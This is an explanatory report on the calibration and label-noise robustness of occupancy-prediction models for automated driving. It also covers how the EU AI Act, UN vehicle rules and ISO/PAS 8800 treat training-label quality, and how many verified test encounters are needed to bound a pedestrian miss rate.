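*Reliable and Calibrated Semantic Occupancy Prediction by Hybrid Uncertainty Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of ten occupancy models on SemanticKITTI in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The prediction rejection ratio measures how well confidence identifies errors. It is 100 percent if discarding the least confident predictions first removes all the wrong predictions before any correct ones, and 0 if this works no better than discarding predictions at random.

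| Model | Input | mIoU | Rejection ratio | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSCNet | Laser | 17.27 | 48.89 | 0.79 |
| JS3C-Net | Laser | 22.77 | 41.09 | 2.94 |
| SSC-RS | Laser | 24.75 | 45.04 | 0.87 |
| VoxFormer | Camera | 13.17 | 42.97 | 5.90 |
| VoxFormer with ReliOcc | Camera | 13.43 | 47.75 | 2.84 |
| SGN | Camera | 15.52 | 44.72 | 5.69 |
| SGN with ReliOcc | Camera | 15.65 | 50.72 | 3.75 |

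The paper concludes that camera models are less reliable than laser models. This is clear for calibration, where all five camera models had errors above 5 percentage points and all five laser models had errors below 3. It is less clear for the rejection ratio, since SGN did better than two of the laser models.

ReliOcc adds a small network that predicts an uncertainty for each voxel. During training, it adds random noise of that size to the voxel's logits. It also blends pairs of voxels in proportions that depend on their uncertainties, so the network learns which of the two is less certain. ReliOcc roughly halves VoxFormer's calibration error without lowering its mIoU.

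Temperature scaling reduced VoxFormer's calibration error even further, to 2.61, without retraining. But it lowered the rejection ratio for whether a voxel is occupied at all from 36.56 to 33.59. Good calibration on average therefore doesn't mean that a planner can identify which predictions are wrong. These averages, like the IoU of occupied space, would hardly change if the model did badly on every person.

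Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Α-OCC*, apply conformal prediction to occupancy in levels, starting with whether a voxel is occupied. They report that their score for this level raises the share of occupied voxels found in safety-critical classes by 45 percent but lowers overall performance by 3.4 percent. Their prediction sets are up to 90 percent smaller than those of the methods they compare against and still achieve the guaranteed coverage.

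Separating the levels would suit OccNL's synthetic noise, which changes most class names but rarely changes a label from occupied to empty. If the calibration labels had 90 percent noise, the first level would still work almost normally. At the second level, a voxel that certainly belongs to a person would need a set containing about 17 of the 19 occupied classes to reach 90 percent coverage.

The same imbalance makes a single confidence threshold dangerous. A model that exactly fits OccNL's labels at 90 percent noise gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 when a voxel is clearly part of a person and 0.999 when it is clearly empty. A planner that accepts only predictions above 0.50 would therefore accept free space and reject every object. By the earlier calculation, DPR-Occ's partial-label loss raises the probability for a voxel that is clearly part of a car to only 0.175.

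The probability of "empty" is much more useful because the noise hardly distorts it. In the earlier example of a voxel that is probably part of a person, the model predicts "empty" but gives it a probability of only 0.24. A planner that requires 0.90 before driving through a voxel would still stop.

No published study appears to have measured calibration, conformal coverage or detection of unfamiliar inputs in occupancy models trained with extreme label noise. Li and colleagues report only IoU and mIoU, and the ReliOcc and α-OCC experiments add no label noise. If Li and colleagues saved their models, they could calculate the calibration error and rejection ratio on the 815 cleaned scenes without retraining. The most useful figure would be the probability the model assigns to "empty" in voxels that contain people, because it would show whether a cautious planner could still avoid pedestrians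 the model no longer detects.

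## What safety rules require of labels

None of the main safety rules for cars, robots and medical devices appears to set a maximum share of wrong training labels, and the rules can be read in two ways. Under one reading, the training labels themselves must be good, which excludes a training set with 90 percent wrong labels. Under the other, the trained system is judged by its results on verified data, so good test results can justify noisy training labels. The European Union's AI Act mostly supports the first reading, while the new international rules for automated vehicles mostly support the second.

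### The wording of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, a binding law, covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems, which include many safety components. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", as well as relevant, sufficiently representative and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must have appropriate practices for labelling and cleaning data, and must identify its shortcomings and ways to address them. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation), reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes clear that "data" includes the labels.

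The article sets the same standard for training and testing data. If a high-risk system involves no training, the standard applies only to its testing data. That exception would make little sense if good testing data were enough for every system, so it supports the data-quality reading.

Two phrases in the article give the performance reading some support. "To the best extent possible" allows for errors that nobody can remove, and hand-checking eight billion voxels is hardly possible. The article also lets developers meet the standard with a combination of data sets, which might mean that a clean test set can make up for a noisy training set. Simply pooling the two would not be enough, because adding 30,000 correct labels to a million that are 90 percent wrong still leaves 87 percent of the total wrong.

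A company would clearly violate the article if it deliberately corrupted good labels, as researchers do in benchmarks. If it could only get labels that were 90 percent wrong, it might comply, but it would have to explain why it couldn't clean more of them. By the earlier estimate, one clean label can be worth a hundred or more noisy ones at that noise rate, so cost would be a weak explanation. The article doesn't specify whether cost counts.

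Technical standards may eventually settle such questions. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), companies that follow the planned European standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026.

### Which products Article 10 covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An annex divides the laws for these products into Sections A and B, and Article 10 applies directly only to products in Section A, such as medical devices. The few provisions that apply to Section B, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, do not include Article 10.

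Cars belong to Section B of Annex I, which includes the two main regulations on type approval, the procedure by which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). The Act amends both regulations so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain new vehicle rules on AI safety components (European Commission, *Article 109*; Mishcon de Reya, *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*).

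| Product | Does Article 10 apply directly? | How its requirements take effect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No | The Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules | None set |
| Aircraft | No | The Commission takes them into account in new aviation rules | None set |
| Robot under the machinery regulation | No | The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation | 2 August 2028 |
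| High-risk medical device | Yes | Directly, unless the Commission limits them because medical device law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |

A carmaker's training labels are therefore not subject to Article 10 today, and future vehicle rules need not copy its wording. Older products also have an exemption. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply, it can keep selling the same product unless its design changes significantly. The recital on this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining on corrected labels would end the exemption.

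### Approval of automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article on a companion regulation, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The article notes that no single performance figure decides the outcome.

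According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, both drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The European Union's existing type-approval rules for automated driving similarly contain criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results.

This approach fits the performance reading, because a manufacturer can defend any training data if it can show that the vehicle is safe. But UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer's safety management must cover the system's full life cycle and pass an audit, so an auditor could still ask how the company checks its labels.

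The new UN regulation binds only those parties to the underlying agreement that have not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). In the United States, the road safety agency is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The possible chapters listed on GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases and testing, but none mentions training data.

Vehicle rules may still move toward regulating data quality. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and monitor them in use. It would not set technical requirements, so even this proposal would probably not lead to a maximum error rate for labels.

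### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed vehicle safety document on training data. ISO (2024) published it as a "publicly available specification", which is less established than a full international standard. It covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. According to its scope statement, it provides properties that developers can use to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk.

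*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera system that detects British traffic signs. Developers have to analyse which faults in a dataset could make the system violate a safety requirement. They must then specify measures to prevent or mitigate these faults.

The option to mitigate faults supports reading the rules as requirements on performance, since a training method that tolerates label errors could count as mitigation. But the developer has to link each measure to a specific fault. Good results with evenly spread label errors would not show that the method works when annotators overlook distant pedestrians.

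In Hawkins's example, labels also have to meet a requirement that every box contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The company trains its annotators and checks a random sample of the boxes, but the example doesn't give a sample size or a permitted error rate. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats annotation as one stage in a dataset's life cycle that needs its own safety analysis.

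Hawkins uses two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to derive the safety requirements. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a model has correctly learned the wrong labels. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes the safety-case approach and does not prescribe a test or passing score.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that companies explain how they established the "reference standard" (the answers that count as correct) and how uncertain it is. The guidance emphasizes test data that are independent of the training data, so it is closer to the performance reading, although it also covers how companies label their training data.

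The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which is also guidance rather than law, is closer to the data-quality reading. The agency expects developers to define quality requirements for their data, including the annotation process, before they train a model.

No regulator or developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected a safety-critical perception system because of the quality of its training labels. An authority's treatment of a model trained on labels that are 90 percent wrong would therefore depend on how it interprets the rules, but the manufacturer would need verified test data under either interpretation.

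### How many verified encounters a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. It tests the system in n independent encounters, each with a pedestrian whose presence someone has verified, and the system misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

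(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a bound of one in 10,000, n has to be about 30,000. If checking one encounter takes five minutes, checking all of them takes about 2,500 hours.

Each miss raises the number.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
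|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it misses one pedestrian in 30,000 on average, it will get through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 37 percent of the time. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent.

An encounter means one pedestrian, not one video frame. Hawkins's example requires correct detection in 95 percent of the frames that show a stop sign within 80 metres. If 1,000 signs each appear in 20 frames, a system that detects 950 signs in every frame and the other 50 in none meets that requirement, but the car drives past 50 stop signs. Wrong training labels can cause this pattern, because a model that has learned to classify a certain kind of pedestrian as vegetation is likely to do so in frame after frame.

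Each type of object and each operating condition also needs its own 30,000 encounters. Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen at night in the rain, and the system misses one pedestrian in 200 under those conditions and none otherwise. A test with 30,000 random encounters will include about 300 at night in the rain, and the system has a 22 percent chance of detecting the pedestrian in all of them. It would then pass, although its miss rate at night in the rain is 50 times the target. Detecting all 300 shows only that the miss rate under those conditions is below 1 percent.

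Hawkins lists six conditions to vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. With three or four levels each, they form 1,728 combinations. Some will be impossible in practice, but testing all of them with 30,000 encounters each would take about 52 million encounters for one type of object.

Manufacturers can reduce this number by setting a less strict target for each part of the system, by testing the hardest conditions and arguing that the system performs at least as well in easier ones, or by combining classes that require the same response. Hawkins gives the example of merging rare signs that warn of different wild animals, which is reasonable if the car slows down for all of them. It would not be reasonable to merge pedestrians with bushes, because a pedestrian may step into the road.

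### Wrong labels in the test set

If the test labels omit some pedestrians, the test provides no information about how the system handles them. Let u be the share of pedestrians without a label. In the worst case, the system misses all of them, so the upper bound on the miss rate for all pedestrians becomes

u + (1 − u) × 3/n

This bound never falls below u, however large n gets. Even after relabelling, 3.8 percent of objects in the Cityscapes data had no label. If the same share of pedestrians had no label, a perfect score on millions of labelled pedestrians could not show a miss rate below one in 26.

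The worst case is pessimistic, since a system may detect people whom annotators overlook. But a model trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned to overlook the same people, so the manufacturer can't assume that the system's misses are unrelated to the annotators' misses.

The opposite error, a bush labelled as a pedestrian, is easier to handle. It makes a correct prediction look like a miss, so anyone who reviews the apparent misses will find it. If one in 1,000 labelled pedestrians is really a bush, a perfect system will appear to miss about 30 in a test with 30,000 labelled pedestrians. But reviewing only the disagreements between the system and the labels is not enough, because it never finds a pedestrian that both missed.

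To show a total miss rate below one in 10,000, a manufacturer could allot half of that rate to unlabelled pedestrians and half to labelled pedestrians the system misses. Being 95 percent confident that both limits hold takes about 74,000 checks of each kind, all without an error. The checks for unlabelled pedestrians need an independent source of truth, such as a test track where staff know where every person is standing.

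Manufacturers can use the same formula to check training labels. If a random sample of 300 boxes contains no errors, it shows that fewer than 1 percent of all the boxes are wrong. But this rate is an average over all boxes, so it could hide a high error rate for distant pedestrians.

### A safety argument for a model trained on noisy labels

A safety argument would first describe where the labels came from and which errors they contain, broken down by class, distance and visibility, and then state where the model works. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the operating range in which the AI system doesn't meet its safety requirements, so that engineers can design the rest of the vehicle around it. A model like DPR-Occ, which scores zero on people at 90 percent label noise, would need another part of the vehicle to detect them.

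The developer has to keep the verified tests separate from training. In Hawkins's example, people not involved in developing the model create the verification dataset and include especially difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

Redundant sensors can reduce testing, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a camera system and a laser system each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. Showing a miss rate of one in 100 takes only about 300 error-free encounters per system.

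Shared training labels undermine this calculation, because both models may miss the kinds of pedestrians that the labels omitted. If such pedestrians make up a tenth of the camera system's misses and the laser system always misses them too, the joint miss rate is at least one in 1,000. Measuring the joint rate directly still takes the full 30,000 encounters. A radar or laser check that uses no learned classifier and brakes for any solid object in the car's path would protect against label errors better than a second model trained on the same labels.

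Runtime monitoring means checking the system while it operates. In Hawkins's example, software can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the model, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. This protects against bad inputs but not against a model that learned wrong labels, since the image of a misclassified pedestrian may be clear. A more useful monitor for such a model would compare its predictions with raw laser measurements and raise an alarm when the laser hits something where the model predicts empty space. The model's confidence is less suitable because label noise distorts it. Conformal prediction can correct for this, but it needs clean calibration labels unless the noise is known.

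In closed-loop tests, the system's output controls a real or simulated car, so testers can see whether the car stops in time. A recorded drive can't show this because the car's path is already fixed. Closed-loop tests also show whether the car brakes for a pedestrian the model classified as a bush, which neither mIoU nor the IoU of occupied space can show. These tests matter even more for end-to-end systems, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions, because there may be no list of detected objects to compare with labels. At an October 2026 meeting, Japan proposed a process for deciding whether such systems need separate requirements.

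According to UN News, the new UN regulation requires virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. For a model trained on noisy labels, the simulation would have to reproduce the conditions in which the labels were bad. If the labels were bad for pedestrians who were hard to see, a simulation in which pedestrians are always easy to see will miss the resulting errors.

After approval, manufacturers have to monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and estimated time to collision had an AUROC of 0.83. If a car calculates these indicators from the same perception model that misses a pedestrian, it will record no near-miss, so the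 monitoring needs data from another sensor or reports from people outside the car.
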